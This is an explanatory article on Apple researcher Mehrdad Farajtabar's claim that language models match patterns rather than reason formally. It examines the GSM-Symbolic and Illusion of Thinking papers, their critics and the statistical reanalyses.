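# Mehrdad Farajtabar on whether large language models reason or match patterns

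## Who Farajtabar is and what the public record contains

Mehrdad Farajtabar is a machine learning research scientist and team lead at Apple. According to The Org's career profile, *Mehrdad Farajtabar*, Farajtabar joined Apple in August 2022 after four years at Google DeepMind and a 2018 doctorate in computer science from the Georgia Institute of Technology. Much of Farajtabar's other research is practical. *LLM in a Flash*, by Alizadeh, Mirzadeh and colleagues, with Farajtabar as last author, presents a way to run a large model on a device with limited memory. The publication list in ML Anthology's *Farajtabar, Mehrdad* includes several papers on continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data after its initial training.

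People outside the field mostly know Farajtabar from the debate over whether large language models reason. A language model is a program that developers train on a great deal of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. By predicting one token after another, it writes sentences, answers questions and produces solutions to mathematics problems, which often read as if someone had reasoned through them. In October 2024, Farajtabar held that the models then available showed no formal reasoning and that pattern matching better explained their behavior.

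### The statements, by date

Farajtabar's public statements on the question, alone or with others, come to five items.

- October 2024, a joint paper. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, altered grade-school mathematics problems and found that models' accuracy fell when the numbers changed or when an irrelevant remark appeared in the question. Farajtabar is the last of six authors, a place that usually goes to the senior researcher, and one of the two to whom readers should write. The paper appeared at ICLR 2025, one of the main machine-learning conferences.
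- 10 October 2024, a thread of 13 posts on X. Farajtabar summarized the paper there and added a view on what larger models would achieve. It is the fullest statement in Farajtabar's own voice.
- June 2025, a second joint paper. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, set newer models puzzles of growing size and found that accuracy fell to nearly zero past a certain point. Farajtabar is again last of six authors, four of whom had also written the first paper.
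- November 2025, a revision of the second paper. It has a new appendix in which the authors answer five criticisms, among them that the models simply ran out of room to write and that they should have had software tools.
- 2 December 2025, a talk at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. Mirzadeh and Farajtabar, in *Beyond Benchmarks*, had an hour in the Expo program under Apple's name. The abstract is public, but there seems to be no public recording or transcript.

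Farajtabar also seems to have given no interview or recorded talk on the subject, and to have posted no thread about it after his first. Posts on X are hard to search, so shorter remarks may well exist. The recorded interview about the work is with his colleague Iman Mirzadeh, first author on *GSM-Symbolic*. Metacast's *GSMSymbolic paper* (2025) lists it as a podcast conversation of an hour and eleven minutes, dated 19 March 2025.

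Farajtabar has made few solo statements, so it matters who made each claim. Farajtabar wrote "we" in the thread because a group had done the experiments, but posted it under one name, so its claims count as Farajtabar's. The claims in each paper belong to all six of its authors, and neither paper shows which sentences Farajtabar drafted or would defend alone. The talk abstract has two authors, and Mirzadeh's statements to interviewers are evidence only of Mirzadeh's opinion.

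Farajtabar's thread makes a stronger claim than the paper does. In the thread, he wrote that the models' behavior "is better explained by sophisticated pattern matching". In the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues offer their explanation as a hypothesis and conclude that the models' reasoning "may be more akin to" pattern matching than to true logical reasoning. Quoting the thread as the paper's finding leaves out that uncertainty.

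### The tests and the models

The argument began with GSM8K, a fixed set of grade-school mathematics word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. It has 7,473 problems for training and 1,319 for testing, and the arithmetic involves only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Developers adopted it as a standard measure of mathematical reasoning, and scores rose year by year.

A rising score on a fixed public test may mean that the models have become better at the skill, or that the test has leaked into their training data. This leak is called data contamination. If a model has trained on the test questions or close copies of them, its right answers may be partly remembered. This easily happens by accident, because developers gather training text from the web, where popular tests are widely available. Outsiders can rarely check for contamination directly, but Shojaee and colleagues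 give indirect evidence from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Human entrants scored higher on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, which suggests that the later exam was, if anything, easier, but the models did worse on it. Shojaee and colleagues suggest, only as a possibility, that the 2024 questions had been online long enough for the models to have trained on them.

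A perturbation test gets around part of the problem. The tester changes features of a question that should affect neither its difficulty nor the method of solving it, such as a character's name, and checks whether accuracy holds. If a model has memorized the original, its accuracy should drop on the altered version. *GSM-Symbolic* is mainly a test of this kind. *The Illusion of Thinking* instead keeps the rules of each puzzle the same and deliberately raises the difficulty by making the puzzle bigger.

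A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer, much as a pupil shows working. It helps in practice, and a reasonable explanation is that the written steps act as extra memory, so the model can store intermediate results instead of having to produce the answer in one go. This benefit doesn't show whether the text faithfully records how the model reached its answer.

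A large reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained further, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to the rewarded ones, such as those whose final answer a program could confirm as correct. OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1 are examples. *GSM-Symbolic* had already tested two early ones, o1-mini and o1-preview, so the 2024 claim covered them too. The 2025 paper concentrates on large reasoning models and asks near the start whether they can reason in a way that generalizes or are "leveraging different forms of pattern matching". All the models in both papers date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them with much stronger ones.

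### Formal reasoning and pattern matching

Formal reasoning means applying rules to a problem's logical structure, so the answer does not depend on names, wording or irrelevant detail. Pattern matching means producing an answer because the problem resembles examples seen in training, without applying those rules.

In an invented problem, Maya has 12 stamps and gives 5 to her brother, and the solver must work out how many she has left. A solver that reasons formally starts with 12, takes away the 5 she gave away, and gets 7. A solver that matches patterns also gets 7, because it has seen hundreds of stories in which somebody gives something away, and nearly all of them ended with the second number subtracted from the first. Their answers to this question, or to a thousand more like it, would not show which solver was which.

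If the problem also mentions that three of the stamps Maya keeps are blue, the formal solver still gets 7, because color isn't part of the question's structure. The pattern matcher may subtract 3 and answer 4, because every number in its earlier examples was used, usually in a subtraction.

This is a small example of how a perturbation test works. A wrong answer is evidence of pattern matching but not proof, since a child who understands subtraction can also be misled by the blue stamps. A right answer doesn't prove reasoning either, because a pattern matcher trained on enough problems with idle remarks would learn to skip them. The boundary between pattern matching and reasoning is also less sharp than the example suggests. Mirzadeh and colleagues grant that language models do more than memorize words and can match "more abstract reasoning steps". At a high enough level of abstraction, the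 pattern "something is given away, so subtract" becomes very hard to distinguish from the rule.

In the thread, Farajtabar contrasts formal reasoning with pattern matching but defines neither. The paper's revised text defines logical reasoning as the process by which a person or machine uses logical steps to reach a "novel" goal. It stresses novelty to rule out the recall of a stored solution. But reaching a novel goal is different from being unaffected by wording. A pocket calculator applies its rules reliably whatever story surrounds the numbers, yet few people would say it reaches novel goals.

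Both papers also use the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, to distinguish real comprehension from its imitation. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, well enough to fool those outside. The example fits poorly with the claim about formal reasoning, because the person follows formal rules flawlessly and lacks only understanding. The experiments mostly test whether a model applies rules, and a system could do that without understanding anything, or understand and still misapply the rules.

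### How the claim reached a wider public

Gary Marcus, a scientist and author who has criticized neural networks since the 1990s, wrote about the paper soon after it came out. In *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*, he called it superb and told readers to read at least the "terrific" thread by its "senior author", from which he quoted the passage on pattern matching. He added his own conclusion that nobody can build reliable agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) on a foundation where an irrelevant word or two can change the answer.

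Marcus also used the result in a broader argument. He compared it with a 2017 study in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang found a similar weakness to distracting text, and with models' failures at chess and at multiplying large numbers. He argued that the remedy was probably to combine neural networks with explicit symbol manipulation of the kind used in algebra and ordinary programming, as he had urged in a 2001 book. Mirzadeh and colleagues do not propose this remedy in their paper. They call for research toward systems capable of formal reasoning but leave open how to build them. People who learned of the claim through Marcus could easily think that Apple had proposed his remedy.

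The second paper drew a louder reaction. The investor Josh Wolfe joked that Apple had "GaryMarcus'd" the language models, and Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, described the result as "pretty devastating". He conceded that plenty of people also fail at the larger puzzles, but argued that machines should make up for human limits instead of copying them. He judged that language models were no direct route to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across nearly all intellectual work. Mirzadeh, the author he quoted, told him that the models' process "is not logical and intelligent". In the paper, the authors are more guarded about how far the results extend, describing their puzzles as "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks".

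The programmer Willison (2025), in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, linked to Marcus's rebuttal of the paper's critics but thought the study itself was mostly a more thorough version of the trick questions people had long used to catch models out. The argument was still going in July 2026, when Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) described the Apple critique as prominent and credible but noted that reasoning models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad soon afterward. It also described Santa Fe Institute research in which such models beat carefully designed reasoning tests by using surface-level shortcuts, so success on hard problems had not settled how the models achieve it.

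### Safety, alignment and existential risk

Toward the end of the thread, Farajtabar lists AI safety and alignment among the areas where accuracy and consistency are essential. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. The point is about reliability. If an irrelevant detail can change a model's answer, people should be careful about where they depend on it. Marcus made a similar point more sharply in 2025, when he wished "good luck" to anyone hoping for alignment or safety without reliability.

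The thread, the two papers and the talk abstract contain no statement by Farajtabar on existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, and none has come to light elsewhere. Farajtabar's position on reasoning doesn't imply a view on that risk either. Someone who thinks language models only match patterns might worry less because the models are less capable than they look, or might worry more because people will trust them with work they cannot reliably do.

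## Pattern matching or formal reasoning: the 2024 claim and its tests

The 2024 argument has two premises. The first is that a formal reasoner would stay equally accurate when a tester changes the names or numbers in a problem or adds an irrelevant detail. The second is that the language models of the time became less accurate. Farajtabar and his co-authors conclude that pattern matching explains the models' behavior better than formal reasoning does. This is an inference to the best explanation, so it also depends on ruling out other possible causes of the lower scores: chance, arithmetic slips, harder questions, or details that mattered more than the testers intended.

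### How GSM-Symbolic works

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 questions from GSM8K's test set into templates with blanks. In one original question, Sophie gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew, then buys a tube of bouncy balls that brings the total to 62. The question is how many balls were in the tube, and the answer is 14. The template has blanks for Sophie's name, the relative and every number. Each number has a permitted range, and the four kinds of toy must add up to the total, so a program can fill in the blanks and calculate the right answer.

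The researchers filled in each template 50 times and arranged the resulting 5,000 questions into 50 sets of 100, with one version of every question in each set. They tested 25 models on all 50 sets. Each model got eight worked examples before each question and had to write a chain of thought. For nearly all models, the researchers used greedy decoding, which always picks the likeliest next token, so a repeated question gets the same answer. For those models, any difference between sets therefore came from the names and numbers. OpenAI's o1 models did not allow greedy decoding.

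Other versions of the exam change the difficulty. One template is a question about the cost of a 60-minute phone call, at 60 cents a minute for the first ten minutes and 50 cents a minute after that. The easier version leaves out the price change. A harder one adds a second price cut after 25 minutes, and the hardest also takes 25% off any bill above $10. GSM-NoOp adds a remark that makes no difference to the answer ("no-op" is programmers' term for an instruction that does nothing). The table gives average accuracy, in percent, for eight of the models.

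| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | One clause removed | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant remark added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 79.5 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 84.4 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 87.6 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Phi-3-medium | 89.0 | 82.5 | 89.6 | 75.8 | 53.1 | 29.4 |
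| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 92.5 | 81.1 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.4 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.9 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 93.6 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names did almost no harm. Five of the six models the paper plots scored slightly higher on average with new names than on the original questions. Changing the numbers did more harm. Gemma2-9b scored 87.0% on the originals, 88.6% with new names, 83.1% with new numbers and 79.1% with both, while Llama3-8b stayed between 74% and 76% across all four versions. On averages alone, the second premise fails for names and holds for numbers only in some models.

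The added clauses are weaker evidence of pattern matching than they seem, because they make the question longer and harder, and a formal reasoner that sometimes makes mistakes would also do worse on them. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that accuracy falls faster than the number of steps grows, though they acknowledge that one clause may not add exactly one step. The accuracy of o1-preview, the strongest model they tested, did not fall.

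### How much of the spread is chance

Gemma2-9b's scores on its best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points, and Phi-3.5-mini's by about 15. Mirzadeh and colleagues treat this spread as a sign of fragile reasoning. They add that even the smaller variation from changing only the names would be surprising in a grade-school student who understood the mathematics.

But each set has only 100 questions, so chance affects the scores. If a model has probability p of answering each question correctly, its score on n questions has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.75 and n = 100, that is 4.3 percentage points. This is the maximum, because questions differ in difficulty, and one that a model nearly always gets right or wrong adds little variation. For Llama3-8b, which averaged 74.6%, the paper reports a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Among 50 sets, the best and worst scores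 typically differ by about four and a half standard deviations, so chance alone could account for a gap of up to 18 points for Gemma2-9b.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov made this objection in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), a statistical re-analysis of the published figures. They also attribute the wider spread on harder questions to chance variation, which grows as accuracy falls toward 50%. Mirzadeh and colleagues had suggested that the spread widened because pattern matching was becoming harder for the models. The statistical explanation is simpler, but it may not account for all of the spread. With two clauses added, Gemma2-9b's scores had a standard deviation of 6.0 points, while chance alone would produce at most 4.9 points for 100 questions at that accuracy.

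The spread still shows that names affect some answers. A solver whose answers did not depend on the names would get the same score on every set in which only the names differed, and no model in the paper's plots did. But the calculation shows that the variation is no larger than one should expect from any solver that makes random mistakes at that rate.

Mirzadeh and colleagues found statistically significant differences in average accuracy between the original and new questions for most of the models they plotted, but their test treated the score on the original questions as exact, although it too came from only 100 questions. Ivanova and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in both scores and found a significant difference in just four of the 25 models. Three did worse on the new questions and one, the base version of Llama3-8b, did better. Two of those four results also look doubtful because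 they may come from a copying error. In the paper's table, base Llama3-8b has exactly the same scores as its instruction-tuned version on four of the five altered tests, and the same is true of Gemma-7b, one of the three that did worse.

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models. Their method accounts for how hard each underlying question is, which suits the data better because every new question is derived from one of the originals. Performance changed significantly between the original and new questions for eight models. The new questions also tend to contain larger numbers, and after the researchers allowed for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight.

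In the question about Sophie's toys, for example, the original total is 62, but the template draws larger totals, between 100 and 500, so it could never produce the original question. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that the larger numbers in this template would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score by about 4.5 points through arithmetic slips alone, close to its overall drop of 5.9. They estimated a drop of less than one point for Llama3-8b.

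Mirzadeh and colleagues had anticipated the worry about arithmetic and tested Gemma2-9b and Phi-3-medium on calculations with answers of up to four digits. Both models were more than 95% accurate on every operation. Arithmetic errors also cannot explain much of the drop in accuracy when clauses were added to the problems. At 95% accuracy per operation, two more operations would turn about a tenth of a model's right answers wrong, but Gemma2-9b lost nearly half.

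### The kiwi problem

The effects on GSM-NoOp are much larger, and chance cannot explain them. In the paper's best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The question is how many kiwis he has. The correct answer is 44 + 58 + (2 × 44) = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8b correctly calculated 88 for Sunday, but then subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

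Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the training data contained similar questions in which such a remark did call for subtraction. They saw other remarks trigger operations too. For example, models often multiplied when a question mentioned a discount, whatever the context. Compared with GSM8K, accuracy fell by 17.5 points (o1-preview) to 65.7 points (Phi-3-mini) across the models in the paper's chart. Ivanova and colleagues, who doubted most of the other results, found this drop significant for every model.

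The researchers then gave each model eight solved versions of the same question without the idle remark, so that it only had to repeat the method. Phi-3-medium rose only from 29.4% to 30.2%, and Llama3-8b from 18.6% to 19.6%. Examples that included idle remarks, with solutions that ignored them, helped no more. Two weaker models improved much more with the solved versions, as Gemma2b rose from 4.7% to 48.3% and Mistral-7b from 16.2% to 62.5%. These results are awkward for a simple pattern-matching account, because copying a method from eight near-identical examples should be among the easiest patterns to match, yet the better models failed to do it.

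### Were the remarks irrelevant?

GSM-NoOp measures reasoning only if the remarks it adds are irrelevant, and for some of them that is debatable. Another of the paper's examples asks how much more ten loaves at $9 cost than ten muffins at $3, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60, but both o1 models subtracted the donated items first and answered $39. That is wrong on a strict reading, though a person could reasonably wonder why the question makes the donation a condition. A question about a bill for school supplies had no such ambiguity. It gave today's prices and mentioned that prices were 10% lower last year, and o1-preview wrongly took 10% off.

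Apple did not release GSM-NoOp, so outsiders have to write their own version to test this. In March 2026, independent researchers wrote one and tested GPT-4o (the August 2024 version), Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on it. They had Claude Opus 4.6 add a distracting remark to each of 1,000 questions from the published GSM-Symbolic set, and 945 of the resulting questions were usable. Accuracy dropped by almost exactly as much as in the original paper. They then had another company's model, GPT-5.5, label each remark as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. It labeled only 117 of the 945 (12.4%) as truly irrelevant. On those questions, accuracy fell by zero to two points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero.

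One remark, that four of the boys in a group were siblings of some of the girls, passed. Another, that a review had reduced three of a player's baskets from three points to two, failed because it could change the total. The researchers conclude that the models' answers mostly reflected a sensible assumption that people who mention a detail in a question usually want the solver to use it.

GPT-4o matters most here because it was in the original study, so two years of progress can't explain its recovery. The rerun therefore counts against the 2024 interpretation itself, as well as against applying it to newer models. But with 117 questions and accuracy near 95%, chance alone can move a score by about two points, so the test rules out a collapse but not a small weakness. The filter may also have removed the most tempting remarks along with the unfair ones, since a remark that looks relevant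 is both tempting and unfair. When Claude Opus did the labeling, it kept 36% of the remarks and agreed only modestly with GPT-5.5, although the drops vanished with either model's labels. Nobody outside Apple can say how many of the original remarks would have passed the filter.

The kind of irrelevant remark added to a problem evidently matters. The Decoder reported that in a test of 13 models by Chatziveroglou and colleagues, irrelevant context hurt performance more than the other changes they tried. But o1-preview's score, which had dropped 17.5 points on GSM-NoOp, barely changed in that test.

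### Whether people do any better

The first premise concerns an ideal reasoner, but the paper supports it by appealing to what a grade-school student would do. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test students or anyone else. Research findings on children are mixed. According to *Word problems*, a review of what makes such questions difficult, extra information lowers students' accuracy because they believe they should use every number in the problem. The models made the same mistake with the kiwis. Shi and colleagues, who built a forerunner of GSM-NoOp in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information misled some children and even adults.

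In *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems*, however, Hickendorff (2021) gave 48 arithmetic problems to 444 Dutch pupils in grades three to six and found that an irrelevant number did not lower their scores in any grade. But her distractions were mild. One problem about a cycling race included the detail that the 684 contestants came from 10 countries, a number with no obvious use in calculating how many finished. The kiwi remark is more tempting because it describes some of the things the solver has to count.

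Only one of these comparisons gave people and models the same altered task. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024), researchers took problems about people working together, where the output depends on the number of people, and changed them to problems about people walking together, where the distance does not. People found the new problems easier, while the models' accuracy fell. In 52.8% of the wrong answers, the models used the method for the original problem and included the number of people in the calculation. This is better evidence of pattern matching than a lower score alone, because the errors can be traced to the original problem.

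So a solver misled by an irrelevant remark, like the child with the blue stamps, may be able to reason formally but do so unreliably. That may be reason enough to distrust a model's answers, but saying that a model reasons unreliably is a weaker claim than the one in Farajtabar's thread.

### From fragile answers to pattern matching

Even where the drops are real, they don't show what caused them. Długosz and colleagues looked for causes by rewording the worked examples and, in some runs, having the model write a short program to do the arithmetic. The results differed among the eight affected models. Phi-2 seemed to have trouble with large numbers, and its drop disappeared when it wrote code. Gemma-2b did better when the examples first listed all the quantities, which suggests that it had been mixing up what each number referred to. For Gemma2-9b and Mathstral-7b, the only explanation the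 researchers found was that the models were repeating patterns from their training data. The researchers could not rule out sensitivity to formatting, and they did not test the effect of irrelevant remarks.

*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) examines how a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, solves such problems internally. The model processes text through 80 successive layers, and the researchers trained simple classifiers to detect what information each layer contained. At the point where the model was about to give its answer, they could no longer detect the names and story words after layer 22. A plan of operations had formed by layer 36, the problem's numbers arrived at layer 40, and the final answer appeared toward the end. To confirm the planning stage, they copied the model's internal state from one problem into another that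 needed one more operation and observed how the result changed.

The researchers then tested the model with irrelevant remarks they had written themselves and traced the resulting errors to the planning stage, where a small group of components was using the remark. When they strengthened the components that counteracted the wrong plan, the model correctly answered about half of the questions that the remarks had caused it to get wrong.

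This weakens the inference that fragile answers indicate pattern matching, at least for this model. The model used an orderly procedure that discarded names and separated the plan from the numbers, which resembles formal reasoning as this debate defines it, and it still had the weakness that Mirzadeh and colleagues took as evidence against formal reasoning. But the experiment does not show how the model chooses its plan. It could choose a plan because the problem resembles earlier ones and then carry out the rest by rule, in which case both descriptions would be partly right.

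### The call for better tests

In the thread, Farajtabar called for "more robust and adaptable evaluation methods". This part of his position has held up better than the explanation, and the 2025 paper develops it. Shojaee and colleagues object that the established mathematics tests are often contaminated and do not let researchers vary one thing at a time. As evidence, they compared large reasoning models with similar models, pairing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek's R1 with V3. Both models in a pair could generate the same total amount of text, over as many attempts as that allowed. They did about equally well on MATH-500, an older set of problems. The reasoning models did better on the 2024 AIME competition, and their lead was larger on the 2025 competition.

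This may be because harder problems bring out a real advantage of longer reasoning, or because the older problems leaked into the models' training data and hid the difference. Humans scored higher on the 2025 exam, which suggests that it was not harder and so favors leakage. But the comparison is rough, since an AIME paper has only 15 questions and different students enter each year. Shojaee and colleagues cite this ambiguity as a reason they turned to puzzles whose size they could control.

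Templates make memorized answers useless and let testers produce a new exam at any time. Testers also get a range of scores instead of a single one, so they can estimate the role of luck. The numbers put into the templates must still match the originals in difficulty, and in GSM-Symbolic the match was not quite exact.

Developers can still train models for a test built from templates. Apple published the GSM-Symbolic templates, so anyone can generate practice questions from them. Developers can also train models on problems that contain distracting remarks. Mirzadeh and colleagues doubted that further training would easily fix this weakness, but *Cutting Through the Noise* reported that two open models improved after training on problems with irrelevant quantities added. The models may have learned to judge relevance, or only to recognize planted remarks. Testing them with a new kind of disturbance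 would help to distinguish these explanations, and researchers keep devising new ones. For example, *GSM-Noise*, by Zhang, Huang and colleagues, altered grade-school problems to resemble the untidy messages that real users write.

A question generated from a template keeps the assumptions of the original, including that it has a sensible answer, so changing names and numbers can't show whether a model will try to solve a problem that makes no sense. In *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), OpenAI's o3 solved all 213 standard problems correctly in each of five attempts, but it also answered 29% of the nonsensical problems as if they could be solved.

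## What scale, longer chains of thought and tools can fix

If language models match patterns instead of reasoning, developers might still be able to improve their performance by making them bigger, having them write longer chains of thought or letting them run software. Farajtabar has taken a position on all three, alone or with co-authors.

### Scale

Near the end of the 2024 thread, Farajtabar predicted that more data, parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and computing power would produce "better pattern-matchers", not necessarily better reasoners. He cited a mistake by o1-preview, the strongest model in the study, which wrongly adjusted today's prices for past inflation on the school-supplies bill. Questions that mention inflation usually call for an adjustment, so the model seems to have applied a pattern it learned in training.

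One mistake is weak evidence for a forecast about future models. The study's other results suggest the opposite, since irrelevant remarks reduced o1-preview's accuracy far less than that of the small models. But o1-preview also had extra training in writing out its reasoning, so that comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

In *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a reply to the 2025 paper, Chan (2025) objects to such forecasts on historical grounds. Chan works at METR, which evaluates AI models. In 2019 GPT-2 could barely write coherent text, and in 2020 GPT-3 could barely do two-digit arithmetic. By 2025 models often completed software tasks that take a person an hour. Chan argues that anyone who calls a limit fundamental should explain why researchers will not be able to remove it when they have removed so many earlier ones.

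The forecast is also hard to test as worded. "Not necessarily" allows for models that reason better, and a skeptic can always attribute a higher score to better pattern matching. A fair test needs a task that a mere pattern matcher should be unable to do, such as carrying out a known procedure correctly at any length or solving a problem nobody has solved before.

### Four puzzles of growing size

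The 2025 paper concentrates on long procedures. Shojaee and colleagues tested models on four puzzles.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves in the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line with one empty space, moving only forward | (n + 1)² − 1 |
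| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs, then growing roughly in line with n |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks from two stacks into one, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to n |

The researchers ran the same two pairs of models as on the mathematics tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked every move, and an attempt failed if it included a single illegal move. They also measured the accuracy of other reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini.

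On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. The reasoning models often found the right solution early and then went on to explore wrong ones. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, so longer chains of thought only raised the puzzle size at which the models failed.

The amount of thinking grew with the size of the puzzle until accuracy was close to collapse and then shrank, although the models were mostly well below their token limit. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on what longer thinking can achieve.

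A more ordinary explanation is that the models avoid working through very long solutions. When Goedecke (2025), in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, gave R1 the ten-disk puzzle, it soon wrote in its chain of thought that "generating all those moves manually is impossible" and began looking for a shortcut. Chan saw much the same with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Tower of Hanoi. From nine disks upward, the model wrote that a full solution would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then listed the wrong moves without working through it. Chan suspects that this comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems, where doing hundreds of steps by hand is rarely a good way to earn the reward. These transcripts account well for the drop in thinking, but less well for the errors at seven and eight disks, where the models had already begun to fail.

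Shojaee and colleagues also put an algorithm for solving the puzzle in the prompt. They expected this to help, because following a method should take less work than finding one, but the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Goedecke and Chan objected that the models had already learned the Tower of Hanoi algorithm, so the prompt added nothing new. In the November 2025 revision, Shojaee and colleagues replied that they had found the same result with Checker Jumping, whose solution is less familiar.

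That reply is weaker for Checker Jumping than for the Tower of Hanoi. The Tower of Hanoi algorithm determines every move, but the one the researchers supplied for Checker Jumping is a backtracking search, which tries each possible move in turn and backs out of dead ends. A model that follows it still has to find the solution, so the Checker Jumping experiment doesn't separate finding a method from following one. The Tower of Hanoi result does show that the models failed to carry out a method they had been given.

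### Running out of room

The most widely shared criticism, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), began as a joke. Lawsen thanked Claude Opus in it for doing most of the writing. The Decoder later reported that Lawsen never meant it as a genuine rebuttal and that it was full of errors, and Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen calling it "obvious satire". But other critics made some of the same arguments seriously, and its point about River Crossing was right.

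One argument was that the models ran out of tokens. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough to list the 4,095 moves for Tower of Hanoi with 12 disks but not the 8,191 for 13. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, also calculated that collapse was inevitable at around 13 disks. In November 2025, Shojaee and colleagues withdrew their Tower of Hanoi results for more than 12 disks.

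They stood by the rest, with good reason. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which need only 127 or 255 moves. With ten disks, which need 1,023 moves, the first wrong move typically came within the first hundred or so, long before the models could run out of space. Lawsen accepts in the revised comment that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that the models cut their answers short because they misjudge how much room they have.

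Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested this by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from where the last had ended. It still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks and often going back and forth with legal moves that led nowhere. Shorter answers were therefore not enough, but they didn't reduce the chances for small errors to do damage, because a wrong move at any stage still ruined the attempt.

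### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each move wrong 1% of the time and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of completing n moves is 0.99ⁿ. That is 73% for the 31 moves of a five-disk puzzle, 28% for the 127 moves of seven disks, 8% for the 255 moves of eight, and about 0.003% for the 1,023 moves of ten. The model is equally reliable at every move, but its score collapses because each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution.

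R1's results look much like this. It solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles. At the same error rate per move, it should solve about 3% of nine-disk puzzles, or less than one expected success in 25 attempts. The paper reports that R1's performance collapses at nine disks. Khan and colleagues complained that the Apple paper never compared its results with such a baseline.

Models usually choose each token partly at random, and some critics blamed the collapse on unlucky choices over a long answer. In their November reply, Shojaee and colleagues turned off the randomness in R1, and it still collapsed, with one fewer disk than before. This rules out unlucky choices as the main cause, but not accumulated errors, because a model that always picks the most likely token can still pick a wrong one.

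*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested the idea more directly. It asked models for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disk labels shuffled so that a memorized solution would not work. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the decline fitted a formula in which small random errors accumulate. The paper treats this as evidence that reasoning had not failed.

So accumulated errors can explain the steep fall on Tower of Hanoi and the failure to gain from a supplied algorithm, but not the results on River Crossing. With three pairs, the solution takes 11 moves, and a model that erred on 1% of moves would complete it about 90% of the time. The models in the Apple study mostly failed it, making their first mistake as early as move 4. Accuracy also collapsed on Checker Jumping with four checkers of each color, which takes 24 moves.

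There is also some evidence that the error rate was not constant. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after move 100 with 10 disks but before move 50 with 12. A constant rate would put the first mistake at about the same move in both cases, though an average over 25 attempts is noisy.

### The impossible crossings

The critics found the clearest mistake in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues increased the number of pairs but kept a boat that held three people, which makes the puzzle unsolvable for six or more pairs. They marked models wrong for not solving those versions.

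In November they withdrew those cases. They explained that larger puzzles need a boat that holds four, which changes the structure of the problem and makes it a poorer test of planning. They added that the main finding was unaffected, because most models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs. That is correct as far as it goes, and the objection about impossible puzzles doesn't apply to the smaller cases.

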